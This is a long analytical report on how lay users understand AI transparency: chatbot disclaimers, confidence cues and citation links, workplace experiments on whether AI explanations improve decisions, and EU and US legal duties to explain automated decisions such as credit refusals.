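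A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, even if they read it every time, because it appears beside both. It can usefully correct the belief that the chatbot is infallible, but users need to see it only once or twice for that. After that, the warning mostly gives the company a defence when users complain.

The European Commission accepts that too many notices can produce "banner blindness", and considers one prominent notice before the first interaction usually enough. It expects periodic reminders in riskier situations, such as financial or health advice, and when users might become emotionally attached to an AI companion. California has a stricter rule for minors. Since January 2026, it has required companion chatbots to remind minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is not a person.

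Users may become attached to a companion even when they know that it is AI, in which case such reminders have no false belief to correct. Gausen and colleagues cite research in which synthetic voices gave listeners a stronger sense of a person than text did, even when the listeners knew that the voice was artificial. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported on a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot before his death by suicide. He knew that it wasn't a real person, and a notice above every chat stated that everything the characters said was made up. One case can't show how often this happens or whether a better reminder would have helped.

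### Confident wording and long answers

Users often judge whether an answer is right by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to exam-style and trivia questions, each with an explanation. With the models' usual explanations, participants overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

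This mistake is understandable, because someone who can write four paragraphs about a question usually knows more about it than someone who can write only one sentence. A language model can write at length about anything, so the length of its answer is a much weaker sign that the answer is accurate.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this probability predicted whether the answer was correct better than participants' judgments did. The researchers therefore also tested explanations that expressed different degrees of certainty in words. When the wording matched the probability, so that a low-probability answer came with a phrase such as "I am not sure", participants' estimates became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

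A much larger experiment appears to show that such cues do harm. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Participants who saw answers with colors indicating the AI's certainty trusted the answers less and were less willing to share them. This happened both when orange marked only the uncertain passages and when green also marked the certain ones, although the drop was smaller with both colors.

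The experiment can't support the broader conclusion in the paper's summary that people trust an answer less when the AI reveals its confidence, "whether that confidence is high or low". No group saw green highlighting alone, so the orange may have lowered trust in both versions while the green partly offset the loss.

It is also unclear whether the loss of trust was bad. Li and Aral made their cues independent of the information in the answers to isolate the effect of the design, so it is impossible to judge whether the colors helped anyone tell good information from bad. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, doubtful wording accompanied answers that were more likely to be wrong, so the loss of trust was useful.

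The two studies are therefore compatible. People respond to signs of uncertainty whether or not those signs are informative. A company that shows accurate signs of uncertainty can help its users judge its answers better, but its product will seem less trustworthy than a rival product that always sounds certain.

A general description of how the system works had less effect. Li and Aral gave some participants Google's own account of its AI search, which mentions pros and cons and credits high-quality web results with reducing errors. On average, it changed neither trust in the answers nor willingness to share them. But participants without a college degree became more willing to share the answers, and people who had never used generative AI became more willing to trust and share them. The description reassured the least experienced readers most, although it didn't indicate whether the answer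 they were reading was wrong.

### What a link seems to promise

A link beside a sentence in a chatbot's answer shows only that the chatbot attached an address to it. Users tend to infer that the page exists, supports the sentence and is reliable. Any of these can be false, even when the ones before it are true. In an answer about vaccine schedules for adults, a link might lead to a real page that covers children, or to a page that agrees with the answer but comes from someone selling supplements.

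Li and Aral showed some participants both answers with working reference links and answers whose references were broken, invalid or invented. References increased trust and willingness to share, and it made no difference whether they were valid. The increase was greater for people with less education and for those who had never worked in a technology industry.

The simplest explanation is that most people didn't check, even though the links were clickable. People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, though an answer with links also has more to click on. Across all the AI answers, participants who reported more trust clicked more but spent less time on each task.

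These participants had nothing to lose by trusting a broken link about tax policy, and they might have been more careful about their own taxes. Links significantly increased trust on three of the nine topics, including inflation and whether AI will replace jobs, but not on vaccines, health care or gun control. People may have held firmer views on those subjects, or the groups may have been too small to detect a modest effect on each topic.

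The experiment also compared AI answers with identical text presented as ordinary search results. Participants trusted the AI version slightly less. This finding is less certain than the others because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed in a further check. If it is real, links may just restore some of the trust that people withhold from AI, which would be fine if the links were good.

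AI assistants often get their sourcing wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, reports an audit by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, in 31% of the answers, and at least one significant problem of some kind in 45%. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

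Broadcasters have a stake in this because they lose readers and credit when an assistant summarizes their work badly. The companies have also replaced the models since then, so the percentages are probably out of date. But the journalists knew the stories and could often recognize their own reporting, which ordinary users can't do. A user who asks about an unfamiliar subject would have to open each link and compare the page with the answer, but the links make the answer look as if someone has already checked it.

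## Reliance: how explanations change decisions at work

Someone who trusts a broken link in an answer about tax policy may never find out whether the answer was right. But employers often record what an AI system recommended, what the employee decided and what happened afterwards, so field experiments at work can test whether explanations lead to better decisions.

An employee over-relies on an AI system by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies on it by overriding it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. Suppose an inspector sees an AI's verdict on each of 100 products before deciding whether the product is defective.

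| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector follows the AI | 60 (appropriate) | 12 (over-reliance) |
| Inspector overrides the AI | 20 (under-reliance) | 8 (appropriate) |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

The inspector agrees with the AI on 72 products. He is right about 68 overall, correctly following the AI on 60 and correctly overriding it on eight. If he had always copied the AI, he would have been right about 80.

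When the company adds explanations, he changes his mind on eight products and now agrees with the AI on 80. If the AI was right about all eight, he is now right about 76 products. If it was wrong about all eight, he is right about only 60. Agreement rises by the same amount either way, so a study that measures only agreement can't show whether the explanations helped.

Explanations can improve results just by being persuasive. Suppose that after reading them the inspector gives up half of his overrides, correct and mistaken alike. He makes four fewer correct overrides and ten fewer mistaken ones, so he is right about 74 products, six more than before. He is no better at spotting the AI's mistakes, and the same persuasion would make his results worse if the AI were usually wrong when he disagreed with it.

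### Stocking handbag stores

Tapestry, the New York company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that advised these allocators. Brown describes the two algorithms in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half of the decisions, the advice came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data, including promotions and holidays. Allocators could work out how the weighted average produced a recommendation, but not how the model did.

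When demand seemed very uncertain, allocators accepted more advice from a model they couldn't interpret than from a simple average, which they could. They also made better decisions with the model they couldn't interpret, although the two algorithms performed about equally well. Overruling the simple average led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong. They made up stories about how the sales figures had led to the recommendation and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting" because the allocators understood the process less well than they believed.

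Suppose a store sold four, six and then ten units of a bag in successive weeks. The algorithm, a weighted average that favors recent weeks, recommends sending eight. An allocator remembers a promotion in the last week, dismisses the ten sales as a fluke and sends five bags. Her objection is reasonable, since the average ignores promotions. But if the store ran out of the bag in the first week, the four sales understate demand, and she has corrected for the promotion but not for the shortage.

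The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability, because the algorithms also used different data and allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. According to Brown, the researchers attribute the difference to the combination of this peer involvement and the allocators' inability to question the model. A cleaner test would give people the same recommendations with and without explanations.

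### Screening health inventions

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, ran such a test at MIT Solve, which holds competitions for socially useful inventions. They asked 228 people to screen 48 entries to a 2024 competition on fair access to health care. Of the screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates, and the rest were students or recent graduates. Each screener had two and a half minutes per entry to decide whether it should advance.

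Every entry had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve considered three objective, such as whether the inventors had at least built a prototype, and two subjective, including whether the entry was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 judged each entry against all five. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: without AI recommendations, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, or with its recommendations and a written rationale for each. The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's, including when they had not seen its recommendations.

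| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | About 60% | About 65% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. Adding a rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a subjective criterion. Screeners followed those rejections 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale than when they did not. On the objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and students responded in much the same way.

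People who disagreed with GPT-4 were not necessarily wrong. The organizers wanted more than half of the entries rejected, so the researchers set GPT-4's pass mark high, and they call the exact threshold somewhat arbitrary. They therefore used a panel of experts as an independent standard for judging the decisions.

By that standard, the rationales did not help. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that screeners made better decisions with AI than without it, but that adding rationales made them follow the AI more often without improving their decisions beyond what bare recommendations achieved. In a newer version of the paper, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. Screeners who read rationales followed more of GPT-4's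 mistaken rejections, turning down entries that the panel would have advanced. Like the inspector, they apparently gave up good overrides along with bad ones, but without his net gain.

When GPT-4 rejected an entry on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked around the page more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were shown a rationale. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that checking may have led these screeners to disagree, or that they may have disagreed first and then looked for evidence.

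### Why explanations can push people either way

Some explanations are easier to argue with than others. Tapestry's allocators knew the fixed rule behind the numbers, so they could blame its known weaknesses for any number they disliked. MIT Solve's screeners read a new argument of about 200 words for each of GPT-4's verdicts, and they could learn nothing from it about GPT-4's weaknesses. To reject the argument, they had to find a flaw in it within two and a half minutes, often on a question with no factual answer.

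The allocators also knew their stores, while the screeners were seeing each invention for the first time. People may resist an explanation when they have a view of their own and it gives them something to object to, but go along with it when it offers plausible reasons on a matter they haven't thought about. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to prove this, but a third experiment supports the part about resistance.

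*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of counselors at a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed, a counselor has to estimate their risk of being out of work for a year or more. The researchers built a model that rated this risk as low, medium or high, and counselors could keep or change its rating. At three job centers, 77 counselors saw only the rating and a risk score. At three others, 79 counselors also saw six factors behind the rating.

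Wan and colleagues found that counselors who saw no factors tended to lower the rating of people with college degrees, whereas the model associated a degree with a higher risk. Counselors might not notice this disagreement if they saw only a "high" rating, but they would almost certainly notice it if "college education" was listed as a reason for the rating.

The researchers later checked who had found work. Across 5,728 high-risk ratings, counselors who saw the factors were less accurate than those who did not, by 3.5 percentage points when the factors did not include a degree and by about 14 points when they did. Most of the additional drop in accuracy came from cases where counselors changed the rating. The explanation seems to have drawn their attention to the one factor they disputed and away from others that mattered.

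The experiment covered only six job centers, so other differences between them could explain the 3.5 points. Those differences are less likely to explain the much larger drop when a degree was listed, because that drop appeared within the same centers. The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020, which means many of these people were looking for work during the pandemic, when a degree may have had an unusual effect. Wan and colleagues also accept that such a conflict could improve decisions if the counselors had information the model lacked. The counselors saw the factors but weren't told why a degree might raise the risk, and they never learned which of their earlier decisions had been wrong.

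### Knowledge that only the human has

Employees often have information that an AI system lacks, such as when a manager has interviewed an applicant but the software was given only the résumé. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* reports an online hiring experiment that tested whether people use such knowledge when they can also read the AI's reasoning.

Participants first judged 20 applicants from ratings of their education and experience, which the AI also had. For the next 20, they also received a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. This rating had the largest influence on the correct answer. Participants always made their own decision before they saw the AI's and earned money for each correct decision.

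| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone benefited from the extra rating, but people who saw reasoning benefited two or three points less. The paper concludes that the reasoning led them to use less of their own knowledge. Part of the difference may instead arise because they started from a higher score and had less to gain. The paper also reports that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was wise. But a higher starting score does not easily explain why agreement with the AI was also four points higher among people who saw reasoning and knew what the AI was missing.

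The participants were not real hiring managers, and a formula determined the right answers. A real manager may not know which facts the software lacks and so would find it harder to judge when to overrule the software.

### Explanations people choose not to see

These experiments all showed people the explanation, but *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) let people choose whether to see it. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers and reviewed pairs of unemployed people who wanted to borrow $10,000. The loans were real. An AI rated one borrower in each pair as having less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%.

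About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations when they could, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants who received a bonus if the borrower repaid were more likely than others to look at the ratings and less likely to look at the explanations. When the instructions drew attention to fairness, they skipped explanations about ten percentage points more often than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment.

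Participants were more likely to override the AI's recommendation if an explanation showed that it had penalized a borrower for being female or not white. Overriding could cost some of them a bonus, which gave them a reason to avoid the explanations. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between participants with and without a bonus at stake almost disappeared. This is good evidence that some people preferred not to know about the discrimination. That preference doesn't explain most of the avoidance, though, since many people with no bonus at stake also skipped the explanations, perhaps because they didn't want to read more.

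The inspector's table can't fully describe these decisions. Someone who overrides a profitable recommendation because it penalizes women has under-relied on the AI's repayment forecast, but she may still have made the right decision.

Chan also found that people undervalue explanations when fairness isn't an issue. In a second experiment, an AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this was the reason for the rating. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate.

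This fact makes the explanation more useful. If the gap caused the rating, the AI has probably misjudged the borrower, and if something else did, the warning still applies. But participants offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before, perhaps because they felt that the certificate had already settled the matter. They offered 23.7% more only after someone had guided them through the logic.

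### Where explanations helped

Explanations can improve decisions when employees can check them quickly. In 2024, Senoner and colleagues reported an experiment with factory inspectors in which an AI highlighted the part of a product where it had detected a defect. The share of defects detected rose from 82% to 93%, the figures that GPT-5.6 Sol quoted beside its circuit-board chart. An inspector can look at the highlighted spot and, if it is only a harmless reflection, overrule the AI without understanding the model.

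When GPT-4 argued that an entry was not good enough, MIT Solve's screeners had no particular part of the application to check. An explanation of an objective criterion should be easier to check. For example, if GPT-4 says an entry has no prototype, the screener can look at the part of the application where a prototype would be described.

Feedback on past decisions can also help. A summary by the business school IESE describes a pricing tool at the fashion chain Zara. Managers tended to override the tool more when they had too many recommendations to check. After Zara gave them clearer information about the revenue their decisions had earned, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. The feedback covered the results of their decisions rather than the tool's reasoning, and the job counselors lacked this kind of feedback.

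MIT Solve has since put an AI screening tool into regular use. It reports that in 2025 the tool halved screening time for more than 2,900 applications while maintaining quality, and that novices benefited most. It also warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unusual but promising ideas. MIT Solve is evaluating its own tool, and it attributes the gains to AI assistance as a whole, so its report doesn't show whether the rationales contributed to them.

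### How far employees resemble the public

Many of these employees are lay users because they have no training in AI. But they know their own work, they make the same kind of decision many times, and their employers can train them and give them feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar rash has none of these advantages.

How much expertise protects people is unclear. At MIT Solve, experts followed the rationales about as readily as students did. Expertise seems to matter more in medicine. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts went along with an AI's mistaken advice about skin cancer, whereas clinicians more often spotted its mistakes. A physician can compare the AI's reasons with the many skin lesions they have seen, but no one at MIT Solve could be sure what a good entry looked like. *When AI explains itself,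 does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes research with primary care physicians and lay people indicating that adding explanations can sometimes do more harm than good.

The workplace results apply best to people who use AI to make their own decisions, such as a patient deciding whether to see a doctor. They apply less well to people who can't override the system, such as Ruth, who was refused a loan, or a gig worker whose app cuts her pay. The unemployed people in the job-center experiment were in the same position, because the counselor saw the six factors and made the decision.

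## Intelligibility as a legal duty

People who can't override an automated decision may still have a legal right to an explanation of it. Some laws also regulate how good the explanation has to be. In the EU, a company can break the rules by sending someone complete and correct information that they can't understand.

When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, such as refusing a loan, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company has to answer in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form" and in plain language. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but it doesn't define these terms. In 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explained what they require for automated decisions.

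### The €10 phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued that it could withhold everything else as a trade secret.

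"Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but CK learned almost nothing from it. Even if she knew that her age and address counted equally, she couldn't tell whether either had helped or hurt her. The score was even less helpful, because it could mislead her. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, it indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. If she believed the score, she would have concluded that the operator had made a mistake or had some other reason to refuse her.

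An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied, although it had told CK nothing more. CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what CK needed. The expert listed, among other things, the formula and the value CK had received for each factor. The list also included scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

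The CJEU ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which data the company had used, and the company could not use its system's complexity as an excuse. A complex formula alone does not satisfy this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because it isn't concise and intelligible enough.

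The court reasoned from the purpose of the right. The GDPR allows people to contest an automated decision, and they can't do this properly unless they understand the reasons for it. If Ruth's lender sent her its forty bands and their weights, she would have the whole algorithm and still not know what to dispute. Under the ruling, a company can still send its formula along with an explanation.

The judges also compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch version refers to "useful" information, while the English word "meaningful" can imply that information is both intelligible and of some value. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. Information such as "equal weighting" is intelligible but has hardly any value.

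The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. Ruth's kinder lender did this when it told her that lower debt repayments would have brought her score to 600. Such an explanation can be short and true even if the model is very complex. But the judgment cites no evidence on how people read such explanations, and most people interviewed about credit limits misread one.

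CK also couldn't have checked such an explanation herself without the expert's list, which might have exposed trade secrets and other people's data. Under the ruling, a company that raises this objection must give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right. CK is therefore entitled to a correct explanation, but she may have to rely on a court or authority to check it.

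In an earlier ruling, from 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. This makes it harder for companies to avoid the GDPR's rule by dividing the work. The phone operator, for example, could have claimed that it only used a score, and Dun & Bradstreet that it only calculated one.

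The 2025 ruling left CK's case for the national court to decide, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). That court still had to determine what Dun & Bradstreet should tell CK, more than five years after she had won in Austria.

### Feeds, and decisions that people make with AI

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms that recommend content to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, it must also let users switch between them easily. The DSA has applied since February 2024, and earlier to the largest platforms, and its rules for platforms exempt micro and small companies, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025).

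Article 27 requires only a general description. A platform can comply without telling a user why she saw a particular video, and it can put the description in a document that few users read. TikTok went further with its "Why this video" panel, but Mousavi and colleagues found that some of the reasons it gave were false. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Checkbox* that explanatory features examined in that study have since disappeared from TikTok.

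The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that humans make with the help of AI. Under Article 86, they can ask the organization that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI must also be on the act's list of high-risk systems, which includes software for hiring and credit scoring. If a manager rejects a job applicant after software has ranked the résumés, the GDPR's right may not apply, because a person made the decision, but Article 86 would let the applicant ask what part the ranking played.

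It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 took effect on August 2, 2026, along with most of the AI Act. But a July 2026 amendment, published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the right appears to be in force while the classification it depends on is not. A rejected applicant could argue that the list is already clear enough, and the employer could reply that no system on it is legally high-risk until December 2027.

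The amended act's high-risk rules will also not apply to software that a company puts into use before December 2027, unless its design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. A bank that doesn't significantly change the design of its old scoring software may therefore never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe one under the GDPR.

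### Refused credit in the United States

US federal law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but since the 1970s lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the principal reasons and to be specific. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she fell short of the required score or did not meet its internal standards. If software scored her, the reasons have to be factors the software used. The regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

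In one respect, the American standard is lower than the CJEU's. According to the CFPB's commentary, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved in too recently. Most people could guess that, but "number of credit accounts" could mean that the applicant had too many or too few. An applicant who guesses wrong may open another account when closing one would have helped.

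The law on deception depends more on what readers are likely to believe. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, has considered a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choices. A statement can be deceptive even if every sentence is true and the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. This standard is close to this report's definition of "misleading". It is harder to apply than Regulation B, because a regulator has to show how applicants would probably understand a list of reasons, rather than just compare the list with the lender's software.

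### What people receive when companies comply

The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, tested what Instagram, TikTok and YouTube send to users who request their data. They used automated accounts to watch 20 to 25 short videos in each of nearly thirty sessions per platform, then compared their own logs with the files the platforms supplied. They also collected files from real users in eight countries.

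The researchers then recruited 400 people in Germany, France, Italy and Spain and showed them examples of the three platforms' files without the platforms' names. Half the participants chose the file they found most intelligible and the one they found most transparent. The other half judged how concise and plainly worded the files were.

| | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing history supplied | One or two weeks | Often about 6 or 15 months | Since the user joined |
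| Test accounts' viewing that appeared in the files | All of the home feed, none of the Reels | 100% | 99.5% |
| Participants who found it most intelligible | 63% | About 18% | About 18% |
| Participants who found it most transparent | 46% | 19% | 35% |

Participants preferred Instagram's file, although it covered the shortest period and left out every Reel (Instagram's short videos) the test account had watched. Nobody can tell from reading a file what the company has left out, so the participants weren't being careless.

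The GDPR also requires platforms to state why they collected the data, how long they will keep it and who else receives it, and none of the three did so properly. Some of this information may appear in their privacy policies. The files came with no guide to their contents and did not explain why users had seen particular ads.

Karnam and colleagues conclude that the files fall substantially short of the GDPR's standards of comprehensibility, but their survey can't show this because participants only ranked the files against one another. Instagram's file could have ranked first whether it was perfectly clear or only less confusing than the others. To measure comprehension, the researchers would have had to ask participants what the files meant.

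The survey also probably overstates how many people use the right. About 72% of participants had heard of it and 29% had made a request, but participants came from a website that recruits people for research studies, and a fifth of the requests were for such studies.

Participants thought a concise file should prioritize relevant information, while a transparent one should disclose everything. The researchers consider these demands contradictory, and no single page could fully meet both. But a company could put a short summary first and the full record behind it. Karnam and colleagues built a browser extension that does this, after asking 120 more people what they wanted to learn from their data. Most of the answers were about simple facts, such as which videos they had watched most. About 17.5% were about why the platform collected the data, who had access to it, how long the platform kept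 it or how to control it. The researchers did not test whether the extension improved users' understanding.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an outside audit every year. Solarova and colleagues read the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024, and compared how auditors had checked the feed controls that Article 27 requires. YouTube's auditors changed the settings and found that the recommendations changed too. Facebook's and Instagram's auditors confirmed that users could find and change the setting, but the passages that Solarova and colleagues quote do not mention checking its effect. TikTok's auditors wrote that they could not get enough evidence to tell whether its settings had worked throughout the period.

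TikTok's auditors gave it a negative conclusion where they admitted such limits, while other platforms passed with weaker evidence. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in this, but they had only four reports, and the pattern depends entirely on TikTok's. They also read only the public versions, so the auditors may have done more than those versions show.

Solarova and colleagues criticize auditors for overlooking users' experience of the controls. A working switch won't much help a user who doesn't know what "personalized" means in a menu. The researchers also cite earlier work which found that the DSA leaves "plain and intelligible language" undefined, so platforms and auditors set their own standards. Solarova and colleagues recommend more audits with automated accounts, which could test whether a switch works but not whether users understand it.

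Some platforms may go further and publish their code. Lay users would learn as little from it as from a formula, but experts could use it to check the platform's claims. X voluntarily published large parts of its recommendation code in 2023 and updated them in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) reviewed the roughly 615,000 lines, starting from the posts a user sees and tracing each decision back to its source. They found 13 dead ends, where code that runs depends on a model, list or setting that X did not publish.

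To rank posts, X uses a model to predict how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each one, then combines these predictions using a set of weights. All 30 weights are zero in the published code because X sets the real values elsewhere. Outsiders can therefore see which reactions X predicts, but not how much each one affects a post's ranking.

Suppose a user wants to know whether paying for a blue checkmark will bring her posts more readers. An expert could have seen from X's 2023 code that the checkmark gave posts a large boost, multiplying their scores by four for the author's followers and by two for everyone else. In the 2025 version those boosts no longer run, but X still passes the author's checkmark to a ranking model that it has not published. If X told her that the checkmark made no difference, no expert could confirm or refute this from the code.

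Bekavac and Mayer accept that X may have good reasons for some omissions, since spammers could exploit detailed moderation rules. They also found that published code can mislead experts. Thirty-six of the references to missing settings looked like dead ends but were in old code that no longer runs.

### A true notice and a second refusal

A company can meet its duty to explain and still leave someone with a false idea of what to change. Suppose Ruth's lender writes: "The main reasons for our decision were your debt repayments and late payments. We also considered how long you have lived at your address. We would have approved your application if your repayments had been 25% of your income instead of 45%."

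Every sentence is true. Ruth then takes a much better-paid job in another city, which cuts her repayments to 25% of her income, and she applies again. But the lender's software awards only 110 points for a new address.

| Factor | First application | What the notice describes | Second application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt repayments | 208 | 268 | 268 |
| Late payments | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| Time at current address | 137 | 137 | 110 |
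| Total | 540 | 600 | 573 |

The lender refuses her again. She believed that lower repayments would be enough, but that was true only if nothing else changed. The notice mentioned her address, but it gave her no reason to think that moving would lead to another refusal.

The notice probably satisfies the GDPR as the CJEU interprets it. It is short and plain, it identifies the data the lender used, and it states how different data would have changed the result. It also serves the purpose the court had in mind, which is to help people contest past decisions. If Ruth's repayments had really been 25% of her income and the lender had recorded them wrongly, she would have known from the notice that the error caused the refusal. But Ruth used the notice to plan her next application.

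Regulation B would not help her either, because the lender gave its principal reasons and has no duty to give advice. She might have a better argument under deception law, where she could claim that a reasonable applicant would take the last sentence as a statement of what it takes to get the loan. The lender would reply that it had only described a past decision and could not have known that she would move. Her claim would be stronger if the lender's records showed that it often refused people a second time because they had moved.

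Adding the sentence "If you move, your score may fall" would have prevented the mistake, but none of these rules clearly requires it. A lender whose software used hundreds of factors could not warn about every change that might cancel out an improvement. It could, however, review cases where people made the change it described and were still turned down, and warn new applicants about the most common causes.

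## Whether lay users should be told less: the argument and its premises

Ruth's lender told her nothing false and probably met its legal duty, but its notice led her to expect a loan that she did not get. A bare refusal would not have raised her hopes. If many people misread such information, perhaps companies should give them less of it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Lay users often misread transparency information.
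2. Misreading it leaves them worse off than receiving nothing would.
3. Companies can't redesign the information to prevent this at an acceptable cost.
4. Experts who received the information instead would protect lay users better than lay users can protect themselves.

The argument is most plausible if companies still tell people that they use AI. Ruth would learn that software had scored her application, that the lender had refused it and where she could complain. The reasons for the refusal would go to a regulator, who could check thousands of refusals at once. A chatbot's users would still get its answers, but no summary of its reasoning.

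A milder version of the argument is that AI systems should explain themselves only when an explanation is likely to help. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang et al., 2025) argues for this using an experiment with 257 medical students in China. Students chose one of five medications in each of 15 written cases. They all saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and about half also saw its reasons. The reasons raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the reasons lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and made students more certain of their choices.

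Khanna and colleagues blame the way language models write. People who are guessing tend to hesitate or hedge, so it makes sense to trust a colleague's fluent explanation more than a halting one. But a language model can give equally fluent reasons for right and wrong advice. If fluency is the cause, models that write better will also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

### How often people misread

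Most people in the disease-risk experiment drew conclusions that the charts did not support, but the researchers' questions may have prompted these mistakes. There is some evidence that people look for missing information without such prompting. When Xuan and colleagues let people question a chatbot about an explanation of a credit score, 77.5% of the questions were about something the explanation did not contain. This figure is rough, because each person had to ask at least ten questions and a language model classified them. Asking about missing information is also different from making it up, but the people interviewed about credit limits often did make it up and rarely recognized that it was missing.

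The premise is more convincing for explanations than for simple facts. A statement like "Software scored your application" leaves little to misread. But even short statements can be misread, and many readers of the label "AI-generated" overestimate how much of the work AI did.

### Explanations compared with silence

People can misread some explanations and still benefit from explanations overall. This is what happened to the medical students. GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases, so the average effect of its explanations on accuracy was:

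0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

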